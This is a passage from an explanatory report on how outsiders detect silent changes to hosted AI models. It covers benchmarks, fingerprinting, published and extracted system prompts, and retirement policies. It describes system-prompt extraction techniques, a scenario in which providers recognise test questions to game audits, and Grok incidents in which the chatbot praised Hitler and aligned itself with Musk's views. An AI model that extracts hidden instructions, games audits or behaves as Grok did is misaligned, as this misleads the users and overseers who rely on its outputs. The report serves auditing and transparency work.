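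Anthropic's denial that it trained Claude to sabotage work has also been neither confirmed nor refuted. The limits in Fable 5.2 do not contradict the denial, because deliberately limiting a skill is different from teaching a model to spoil a project. The Keeper timeline does not contradict it either, because the timeline records what Claude did, not what Anthropic trained it to do. Confirming the denial would require Anthropic's training records, or repeated tests in which Claude worked as well on projects it might object to as on other projects.

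Arbus also wrote that Anthropic was "not in the practice of intentionally disrupting users' work". This is close to the April promise, but "not in the practice of" is weaker than "never", and he acknowledged the June exception in the same post.

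## How outsiders can test whether a model has changed

Most of the firm evidence about past changes comes from developers' postmortems or customers' logs. People without either can send a model the same requests at different times and compare the answers. This is difficult because an unchanged model often answers the same question differently.

### Why identical weights give different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the serving system picks each token at random. If the weights give token i the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

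exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with scores of 2 and 1. The system picks the first about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 99% of the time at 0.2. At zero, it should always pick the first.

Answers can vary even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that a graphics chip repeating the same large multiplication gets exactly the same result every time. The unpredictable order in which parallel calculations finish, which many engineers blamed for the varying answers, is therefore not the whole explanation.

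The main cause is that the load on the servers varies, according to a passage from the post quoted by Willison (2025). A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which numbers are added. Other people's traffic can therefore change the last digits of a token's score. If two tokens are almost tied, this may change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

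LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) measured the effect in SGLang, a program for serving models. Over 50 trials in normal mode, a single prompt produced three or four different outputs, and one of the longer prompts produced as many as 18. In deterministic mode, every prompt produced only one output.

Outsiders can't usually turn on such a mode. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran two small open models on their own machines and compared the output with that of commercial services, always taking the most likely token. Across 100 prompts, the answers never matched exactly. A single changed answer therefore isn't evidence that the model has changed. A tester has to collect many answers on each of two dates and check whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

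### Repeated benchmarks

The most familiar test is to run a set of tasks with known solutions before and after a suspected change and compare the success rates. The number of tasks needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of catching a real change. For a fall from 80% to 77%, this comes to about 2,940 tasks per version. The 1,500 tasks given earlier for the same fall would catch it only about half the time.

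| Fall from 80% | Tasks needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 1 point | About 25,600 |
| 3 points | About 2,940 |
| 5 points | About 1,090 |
| 10 points | About 290 |

BridgeBench's first score for Claude Opus 4.6 came from six tasks.

Testing both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a model always solves 70% of the tasks, never solves 10%, and solves the remaining 20% half the time. All the chance variation comes from that last group. If a change lowers the success rate in that group from 50% to 35%, the overall score again falls from 80% to 77%, but the tester can detect the drop with about 830 runs per version, spread evenly over the tasks. The result applies only to those tasks, so the tester has to choose ones that resemble the work people are complaining about.

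MarginLab, an independent group, runs a public benchmark that tests the latest version of Claude Code every day on tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a collection of programming problems. According to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem prompted the project. Because the benchmark runs Claude Code itself, it can detect faults in the harness that a test through the API would miss.

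*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that the tracker runs 50 tasks a day and lists how far the success rate must move to be significant at the 5% level. The threshold is 13.8 percentage points for one day, 4.8 for a week (350 tasks) and 2.3 for four weeks (1,400 tasks). The thresholds seem to be calculated as if the earlier success rate were known exactly. If that rate also came from 1,400 tasks, about half of them successful, the four-week threshold would be about 3.7 points.

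In late January 2026, qwesr123 pointed out in the Hacker News thread *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the previous month. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic replied in the thread that the company had introduced a fault in the Claude Code harness on January 26 and reversed it on January 28. He did not say what the fault did.

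His reply doesn't confirm the tracker's finding, though it appears to, because the fault can have affected at most three of about 30 daily runs. To lower the month's average by 4 points, it would have had to cut the success rate by about 40 points on each of those three days. The rest of the drop could have come from other updates to Claude Code or from chance, since 4 points is barely above the stricter threshold. The tracker could also have missed the fault entirely. The threshold for 150 tasks over three days is about 8 points, so a fault that lowered Claude's success rate by 5 points would probably have gone unnoticed.

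A tester who checks a model every day at the 5% significance level will get about 18 false alarms a year, even if the model never changes.

In the same discussion, a co-creator of SWE-bench, an older benchmark, recommended that MarginLab use 300 tasks and run them five or ten times a day. That would help, but it is expensive. MarginLab's operator estimated that running the existing 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices, or $2 to $3 per task. At that rate, testing each version on the 2,940 tasks needed to detect a 3-point drop would cost roughly $6,000 to $9,000. An earlier public tracker, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

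OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, for instance because the automatic check rejects correct solutions. MarginLab uses a selected subset, so a smaller share of its tasks may be broken. A task that every version of the model fails wastes one of the day's 50 attempts, but it doesn't create a false decline.

Benchmarks are also poor at detecting compression. Cai and colleagues ran four of them on five open models and on copies with weights rounded to 8 bits. Meta's Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on general knowledge, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. On a set of hard science questions, the copy did better, with 33.2% against 29.6%. A customer may not mind compression that doesn't lower scores on any task they care about, but a developer's denial that it had compressed the model would still be false, and a benchmark would not have exposed it.

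### Comparing collections of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test that checks only whether two collections of text could have come from the same source, so it doesn't need correct answers.

Their main experiments used 25 prompts, each the beginning of a Wikipedia passage in one of five languages, and collected an average of ten continuations per prompt from each source. Each continuation was at most 50 tokens long. The test then takes pairs of continuations of the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the two sources is

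(average matches within the first) + (average matches within the second) − 2 × (average matches between them).

Suppose two continuations from the original model match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two from the service under test. If a continuation from one source matches one from the other at only 9 positions on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. For two copies of the same model, it would be close to zero. To check whether 6 could arise by chance, the tester can pool the continuations and repeatedly split them at random into two groups, recalculating the distance each time. If hardly any random split gives a distance as large as 6, the sources probably differ.

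In simulations, this test detected compressed or watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4% across cases. It was much worse at detecting the mildest compression, from 32 bits to 16. It nearly always told unrelated models apart, but it distinguished between models in the Llama family only about three-quarters of the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, using Meta's published weights as the reference. The test flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's services failed every test. Its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Services from Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. (Liang co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses. It adds that no company saw the results before publication.)

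The flags did not show what the companies had done. Perplexity's answers, for example, varied less than the original model's. Perplexity may have used a different model, or it may only have ignored the temperature the testers requested.

Cai and colleagues later found the test less powerful. It detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better with larger models, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy and the rest from the original, the test flagged the mixture no more often than it flagged an unchanged model. A provider that compresses the model only at busy times could therefore escape detection if the tester spreads requests over the whole day.

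### Tracking token probabilities

A token shows which option won, but its probability also shows by how much, so a tester who can see probabilities needs far fewer requests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. (Log probabilities are closer to zero for likelier tokens.)

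These figures also fluctuate with server load, so the method averages them. If three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 one day and −0.7, −1.0 and −3.3 the next, the differences are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.23. Randomly reshuffling the two days' replies again shows how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

Chauvin and colleagues compared the method with two others on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Some alterations were as slight as training on one extra conversation. The scores below measure how often a test gives an altered model a higher change score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

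| Method | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' text comparison | 0.670 | $146 |

The researchers also checked 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months in 2025 and identified 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four affected open models, whose users might have expected the most stability. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details.

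The researchers found no changes in the 19 OpenAI services they tested, which included the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06. This is rare outside support for a developer's claim that its snapshots stay fixed. But to avoid false alarms, the researchers counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above a service's recent average, so they could have missed small changes like those they detected in the laboratory. The result also applies only to the API, not to ChatGPT.

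The method's biggest weakness is that developers have to supply the probabilities. Only 23% of the services Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, supplied them. According to Cai and colleagues, Anthropic did not offer them in March 2025. OpenAI does not offer them for GPT-6 Astra. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This made one-token checks impossible there, although OpenAI's own API still allowed them.

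### Fingerprints from short answers

Two methods from 2026 get similar information from text alone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes one that looks for "border inputs", which are prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost equally likely. Even a slight change to the model can make one of those tokens clearly more likely than the others.

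The tester sets the temperature to zero, sends each of many one-token prompts three times, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a baseline. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt. If the model has not changed and a prompt's two answers are equally likely, it gives the same answer three times in a row with probability 1/4. All five prompts would do so in only about one of every 1,000 checks, so if they do, the model has probably changed.

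The method depends on the small variations that prevent exact matching. Without them, a model at zero temperature would give the same answer every time. The method scored 0.9 on a similar set of altered models, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. At that price, the best competing method that used only text scored 0.61.

The researchers found border inputs for 78% of 131 commercial services. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 services for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog explains one of them. The company had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method failed on two services because their models reasoned before answering and the services hid the reasoning.

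*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on how models choose at random. When asked to pick a number, letter or color from a list, each model picks some options more often than others. The test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 5,000 stored answers from a source the tester trusts. It applies a standard statistical test to each question, then combines the five results with a formula that lets a strong difference on one question count even if the other four show none.

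They tried this test on 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four they examined most closely, it was right more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. These figures are for cases where one model was completely replaced by another. Changing only the instructions or settings could also set off the test.

Testers can also use these habits to estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute. If the advertised model picks 7 in 40% of its answers and the substitute in 10%, a service that returns 7 in 34% is probably sending a fifth of its requests to the substitute. With only 50 answers, though, the estimate would have a standard error of about 22 percentage points. A good estimate needs thousands of answers, or several questions on which the models differ sharply.

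### What each method can detect

| Change | Repeated benchmarks | Text comparison | Token probabilities | Short-answer fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Only if scores move | Usually, if the models differ clearly | Yes, even slight retraining | Yes |
| Compression | Rarely | Mixed results | Yes, with a good baseline | Probably, judging by other small changes |
| New system prompt | If it affects the tasks | Often | Often | Often |
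| Routing of some requests | Only if it affects test requests | Weak when the share is small | Only if it affects test requests | Can estimate the share, with many answers |
| Fault in under 1% of requests | Only with a huge sample | No | Very unlikely | Only with a huge sample |

The last row describes Anthropic's misrouting fault of August 2025, which at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. In the example with the number 7, misrouting that share of requests would lower the frequency of 7 from 40% to 39.76%. A tester would need about 650,000 answers from before the change and as many from after it to detect that drop with the usual 80% reliability.

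Routing is also difficult to test because it can depend on the message or the account. OpenAI's safety router reacted to emotional messages, and its cybersecurity checks to suspicious code, so a test that sends the letter "x" would never trigger either. If the developer downgrades particular accounts, a tester with an unaffected account will find nothing wrong. Testers therefore need to send the kind of message involved in the complaints, preferably from the kind of account involved.

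The API tests don't cover the product built around a model, so none of them would have caught the three faults in Claude Code in the spring of 2026. A benchmark run through Claude Code would have caught the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning only if the benchmark left sessions idle for more than an hour.

### Why a detected change does not reveal intent

The same change in a model's answers can have an innocent cause or a deliberate one. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered system prompts in three incidents. Chauvin and colleagues report that two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An outside test might have detected all three changes, but it could not have shown whether an employee or a bad update was responsible.

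A pattern over time can suggest that a developer has changed a model, but it isn't conclusive. If answers are worse every weekday afternoon, the developer might be compressing the model to cope with demand, or the system might have a fault that appears only under heavy load. Slight differences between busy and quiet hours are normal even when the model is unchanged, because load affects how requests are batched, which in turn affects rounding. There is no reason to expect rounding alone to make answers worse on average, so a repeated fall in benchmark scores at busy times would be much stronger evidence than a change in wording or probabilities. Such a fall would contradict a claim that quality never varies with load, but not a claim about the developer's motive.

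### Closed models and recognizable tests

Anyone can download Llama's weights, run them, and compare the output with what a company serves under that name. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do this with GPT-6 Astra or Claude. A customer who buys access through a reseller can instead use the developer's own API as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this to test unofficial sellers of closed models. The paper warns that passing does not certify that a seller is honest, because the test covers only the answers collected.

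When the developer is under suspicion, outsiders can only compare the model with its own past behavior. A tester who starts after the complaints begin has nothing to compare with, which is why there is so little outside evidence about GPT-4 as it was in spring 2023. A fault present from the first day would also look normal, because it would be part of the baseline.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers and found that none lets outsiders verify that the model answering requests is the one used in the developer's published safety tests. Six of the nine also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way, so a tester may risk losing access.

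A developer could also cheat by recognizing the test. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider might keep a list of known benchmark questions, send matching requests to the genuine model, and answer all other requests with a cheaper one. MarginLab draws its tasks from a known benchmark, and an hourly request for the letter "x" is even easier to spot. None of these studies found OpenAI or Anthropic doing this, but a good result on a public test is weaker evidence when the developer could have recognized the questions.

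Testers can make cheating harder by keeping their questions private, changing them often and using ordinary accounts. Border inputs help because each tester can find a different set. Chauvin and colleagues found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs among 20,000 prompts for each of nine small models. A developer could still treat all very short requests differently, but this could create inconsistencies that other tests might reveal.

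Cai and colleagues see trusted hardware as a more reliable solution. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a protected area and certify which software and weights are in it. In a trial with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced total output by less than 3% and increased the wait for the first token by about 16%. Customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer, and the developer would have to agree to offer the certificates. To settle complaints like those about ChatGPT and Claude Code, the certificates would also have to cover the router, the system prompt and the settings, because a certificate for the weights alone would support only the claim that the weights had not changed.

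## Published system prompts and what they can prove

Developers can also publish their system prompts, so that customers can read the standing instructions instead of guessing them from the model's answers. If the developer keeps dated versions, a reader can compare two to see which sentences are new.

*Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the system prompts for Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic had added a long section against reproducing song lyrics, within days of news that two music publishers were suing it. It had also told Claude to keep responses "focused, brief, and concise" and to explain things with a high-level summary unless the person asks for depth. Someone who found Fable 5.1's explanations thin could read that line, ask for an in-depth answer and see whether the problem went away.

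Changes to the prompt of a model already in use are more relevant to complaints of decline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists 25 published prompts for 13 Claude models. The count seems to include each model's first prompt, so Anthropic had changed existing models' prompts about a dozen times. On November 19, 2025, it changed the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 to say that the models need not apologize to people who insult them. A user who thought Claude had become less apologetic that week could have been right, although the model's name was the same.

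Readers can learn nothing about most of the other layers from a published prompt. In the Heron example, the developer's published prompt would have been the same on Monday and Tuesday, because the app cut the contract before the model received it. A developer can also retrain the weights, lower the reasoning effort, adjust a router or tighten a safety filter without editing the prompt. Tool descriptions are often separate from the prompt, and a harness can add more instructions during a conversation. For example, Willison notes in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that Codex inserts extra prompts at the end of a turn when a user sets a goal.

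### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic began publishing Claude's system prompts on August 26, 2024, while users were complaining about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* reproduces the announcement by Alex Albert, whose denial that month had not covered the system prompt. He promised to log changes to the default prompts used on Claude's website and in its mobile apps, and said these prompts did not affect the API.

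The first prompts were all dated July 12, according to Willison's *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024). If the page was complete, the main prompt for 3.5 Sonnet had stayed the same for more than six weeks, so a new instruction in it could not explain a decline that began in August. But Anthropic had released the model in June, and the page did not include an earlier prompt. Users who thought Claude had been better at launch could not use the page to check whether the prompt had changed between launch and July 12.

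As of 2026, Anthropic warns that it publishes only one of several versions of the core prompt. An earlier copy of its page did not include this warning. Anthropic may have started using more versions, or it may only have started mentioning them.

| Text that Claude may receive | Does Anthropic publish it in 2026? |
|---|---|
| Core prompt in some chats with web search off | Yes, with dated versions for some models |
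| Core prompt in other chats | No |
| Tool descriptions in the chat apps | No |
| System prompts of Claude Code and Cowork | No |
| Instructions for API requests | The published app prompts do not apply |

Claude's published system prompts have lacked tool descriptions since at least May 2025, when *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) had to rely on leaked copies. In April 2026, Willison got the descriptions by asking Claude for an exact list.

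These gaps can make comparing two published prompts misleading. Anthropic told Claude in Fable 5's prompt that it could end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. Fable 5.1's published prompt omits this rule, so a reader would conclude that Anthropic had dropped it. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described a detailed procedure for ending chats and attributed it to an unpublished block of text that follows the core prompt. This is only the model's account, but if it is accurate, Anthropic had moved and rewritten the rule.

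Anthropic's published prompts would not have revealed the 25-word limit of April 2026, because it was in Claude Code's prompt, which was not among them. A dated log of that prompt would have shown the new line on April 16, a week before the postmortem. Readers would still not have known that the line made the code worse, which Anthropic itself had missed in several weeks of testing, but they would have had a specific sentence to test. The log would not have revealed the lower effort setting or the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning.

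Skilled users could also have found the limit by recording the requests Claude Code sends from their own computers. Willison intercepted the system prompt this way in October 2025. But to know the limit was new, a user would have needed a copy of the prompt from before April 16.

### Grok's prompt in February and May 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has had more trouble with system prompts than any other developer discussed here. In February 2025, users found that the prompt for its chatbot Grok included an instruction to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. He said an employee had made it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed it once people pointed it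 out.

At the time xAI had no public archive of its prompts, so users could read them only because Grok would display them. Babuschkin's confirmation shows that the text they found matched the running system. He argued that the episode proved the value of open prompts. But The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) notes that the same prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this was only to keep the prompt from appearing in ordinary answers.

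The visible text proved that somebody at xAI had written the instruction, but not who had written or approved it, so Babuschkin's denial that Musk was involved remains unresolved.

By April, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, Musk's social network. The Decoder got the same cautious answer from Grok 2 and Grok 3 and suspected a deliberate change. A dated archive of Grok's system prompts might have shown whether xAI had made the change there.

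On May 14, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Someone had bypassed the company's review process, according to the statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub from then on, so that the public could review "every prompt change that we make to Grok".

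xAI's statement did not identify the employee or reproduce the altered text. Because the archive opened only after the incident, outsiders could not compare the prompt that caused it with the one before. Grok itself told users that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but a chatbot has no way of knowing who edited its prompt. Whether the change was really unauthorized is unresolved.

### The July failure

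The first serious test of xAI's promise to publish Grok's system prompts came within two months, on July 8, 2025, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". This time the prompt was public. Willison guessed that two of its instructions were the cause: one to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and another not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI may have shared his suspicion, since it removed the second instruction that day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

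Four days later xAI blamed different text. Its engineers had tested the instructions piece by piece and identified lines including one that told Grok, "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct," and another that told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Willison found that the first line did not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. The archive therefore did not match the running system, and a careful reader had relied on it and suspected the wrong sentences. Willison noted that xAI updated the archive by hand and urged the company to update it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

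xAI also said that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". It traced the problem to an update to code upstream of the bot, which had been active for 16 hours, according to the apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). If this means that nobody had changed the weights, nothing contradicts it, but outsiders could not check. If it means that the model played no part, Musk's own comments count against it. He wrote on July 12 that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reports. The programmer Ian Bicking similarly objected that a small change to the prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism. The denial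 is unresolved on the narrow reading and doubtful on the broad one.

In another fault that month, the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts when people asked for its opinion. xAI said the model knew xAI had made it and inferred that it should align itself with the company. If so, the fault came from outside the prompt, and there was no instruction to consult Musk for readers to find. xAI did publish its fix, a new line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

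### The archive in 2026

xAI has not kept the archive current. In the September 2026 GitHub listing of SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself there, the prompt archive was last updated on November 18, 2025. Two of the company's other projects had updates from September 10, 2026. The Future of Life Institute puts the last prompt update in December 2025, but either date leaves a gap of more than eight months.

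The prompts probably changed during the long gap, because xAI released newer models in that time. The Future of Life Institute's index includes safety scores for Grok 4.3 from May 2026. Anyone using the archive to investigate a complaint about a 2026 model would be reading instructions for an older one.

The archive had gaps even when xAI was updating it. The Future of Life Institute lists prompts for Grok's main chat and for its bot on X, but none for the characters that Grok can play. 404 Media reported in *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* that Grok's website was exposing those prompts. In one of them, xAI told the character to convince users of conspiracy theories.

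xAI has since opened up a different product. In July 2026 it released the code of its coding assistant, Grok Build, including the main system prompt. According to Willison (2026), the code arrived as a single upload without earlier versions, so it could not show how the prompt had changed before then.

### Comparing published and extracted prompts

Because a developer chooses what to publish, outsiders often try to get the system prompt from the model itself. The simplest method is to ask for an exact copy. Willison did this with ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025. He tried several approaches and got the same text each time, which would be unlikely if the text were invented, and this persuaded him that it was real.

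A model's answer is also evidence of a hidden prompt when it contains details that could not have come from its training or the user. When Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through the API in August 2025, it gave the correct date, which he had not supplied. OpenAI must have been adding text to his request. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what seemed to be the hidden prompt, which set the model's "oververbosity" to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison then asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity without mentioning a number, and it answered "about 3/10". Although his question supplied the unusual word, the matching number is good evidence for that line, but not for the whole extracted prompt.

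Extraction can also fail in ways that are hard to recognize. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version, refused to reveal its prompt. Willison first took this for a deliberate restriction, but later added that the app might be failing to display the prompt's formatting. Another user got a prompt out of Grok 4 Heavy, but the model could have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt in a web search and repeated it. An extracted prompt that matches the published one is therefore weak evidence if the model can look it up.

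Even a successfully extracted prompt may have been edited before publication. Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who published a prompt he had extracted from Claude, described "various complications" in getting the model to write it out (quoted in Breunig, 2025, *Claude's System Prompt*). He had also cleaned up the text to make it easier to read. Differences between his version and the official one could therefore come from his editing.

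An extracted prompt comes from one conversation, and other users may get different instructions. If a developer adds an instruction to a random 5% of chats, a tester who extracts the prompt from 20 chats has a 36% chance of missing it (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36) and needs 59 chats to get that chance below 5%. If the developer assigns the instruction by account, a tester with one unaffected account will never see it.

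The most convincing evidence that a published system prompt differs from the one in use is a specific sentence that several people extract independently and that the published version lacks. The developer can then confirm the sentence, as xAI did in February 2025. Failing to find such a sentence is much weaker evidence that the two prompts match.

### Why developers hold text back

The Future of Life Institute found that only two of nine developers, Anthropic and xAI, disclosed the prompts of their deployed models. It gives OpenAI no credit, although the instructions for Codex are public. Readers of those instructions found that OpenAI had told GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Anthropic has made the opposite choice from OpenAI about what to publish, releasing the prompts for its chat apps but not for Claude Code.

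Anthropic's page gives no reason for leaving out the other versions of its prompt, and most of the usual ones come from outsiders. The Decoder's *Anthropic reveals some of Claude's secret sauce* reports that companies typically treat prompts as trade secrets. Crowley (2024), in *Anthropic's AI secrets exposed*, suggests that companies may also fear prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text meant to override the developer's instructions. Knowing the exact wording of those instructions could make them easier to work around.

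Both concerns are reasonable, but secrecy gives limited protection when users can extract so much of the text. Competitors and attackers have good reason to try, while an ordinary customer who wonders why Claude has become terse probably won't. The case for secrecy is stronger for instructions that help detect abuse. A developer could withhold those and publish the rest, noting where it left something out and when the hidden part last changed.

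A regulator can see more than the public. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed the code, and xAI has signed its safety and security chapter. These reports go to the EU's AI Office, so customers can't use them to check a denial.

### Which denials a prompt can test

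A published prompt is most useful for refuting the claim that nothing changed, because one new sentence in a dated log is enough to disprove it. Confirming even the narrower claim that the prompt stayed the same requires a complete log that matches the prompts in use. xAI's archive did not meet that condition in July 2025. Anthropic's log can support such a claim only for the version of the core prompt it covers.

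Checking the claim that nothing got worse requires testing the model's answers. A published prompt can suggest what to test, and a customer with API access to the same model could run the same tasks with the old and new prompts. That would isolate the effect of the wording, though the result might differ in the app, where Claude also receives tools and unpublished text.

A system prompt is better evidence of a developer's intent than a change in the model's answers, because instructions do not appear by accident. Whoever wrote the line telling Grok to ignore certain sources must have wanted it to do so. But that person may not have had the company's approval, and a deliberate instruction can have unintended effects, as Claude Code's word limit did.

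A developer's claim that it did nothing to save computing power is the hardest to test with published system prompts. In Fable 5.1's prompt, Anthropic says that answers should be brief to avoid overwhelming the person. Shorter answers also take less computing power, and Anthropic could have written the same sentence for either reason.

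## Dated model versions and notices of change

API customers can guard against some silent changes by requesting a dated snapshot instead of an alias. Chat users mostly don't have this option, so they depend on the developer to announce changes.

### A program on the day of an update

On June 27, 2023, OpenAI moved the alias "gpt-4" from the March snapshot, gpt-4-0314, to the June one, gpt-4-0613. Suppose a programming school had GPT-4 write model solutions and ran the code automatically. The version it got depended on the name in its requests:

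| Name in the request | June 26, 2023 | June 27, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4 | March version | June version |
| gpt-4-0314 | March version | March version |
| gpt-4-0613 | June version | June version |

If the school requested "gpt-4", it got a different model on June 27 without anyone there editing the program. In tests by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, most of the June version's answers failed as delivered because it put quotation marks around its code. If the school's exercises were similar, most of its solutions would also have failed from that day on, and its engineers would have found no cause in their own records.

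If the school had requested gpt-4-0314, nothing would have changed that day. The school could have tried the June version separately, noticed the quotation marks and added a line to remove them. Switching would then have helped, because the June version wrote more correct code than the March version once the marks were gone.

OpenAI still handles aliases in much the same way. On January 13, 2026, it moved "gpt-realtime-mini", the alias of a small voice model, to a snapshot it had released four weeks earlier, and listed the previous version's dated name for customers who wanted to keep using it. Customers had time to test the new snapshot, but OpenAI gave no advance notice in its changelog of when the alias would move.

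A dated name only postpones the switch, because requests fail once the developer retires the snapshot. An alias can stop working too, as "gpt-realtime-mini" will on January 20, 2027, along with the snapshot it now points to.

### What the developers promise

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish minimum notice periods for retiring a model from the API. OpenAI makes an exception when safety or compliance concerns require it to act faster.

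| Kind of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5, June 11 to December 11, 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialized versions and image models | 3 months | GPT Image 2, November 10, 2026, to February 10, 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | Much shorter, such as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber preview, November 5, 2026, to February 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5, November 23, 2026, to January 22, 2027 |

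Not every OpenAI retirement fits these periods. On October 14, 2026, the company announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions would leave the API on January 14, 2027. That gave companies still using them three months' notice, although the models appear to qualify for six under OpenAI's current policy. OpenAI gave no safety or compliance reason on the page. The retirement of the older of the two GPT-4o snapshots was hardly a surprise, since it had been available since August 2024.

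Anthropic has always given at least its minimum notice before retiring a model, though recently it has barely done so. Its *Model deprecations* page lists every retirement notice since 2024. In January 2025, the company gave customers six months to move off Claude 2. Each of its six notices since December 2025 gave them 60 to 62 days. The page also lists an earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release.

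Retiring models also makes old denials harder to check. Anthropic removed Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, two of the models affected by the faults of August 2025, from its own API in June and August 2026, so outsiders can no longer test them there. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

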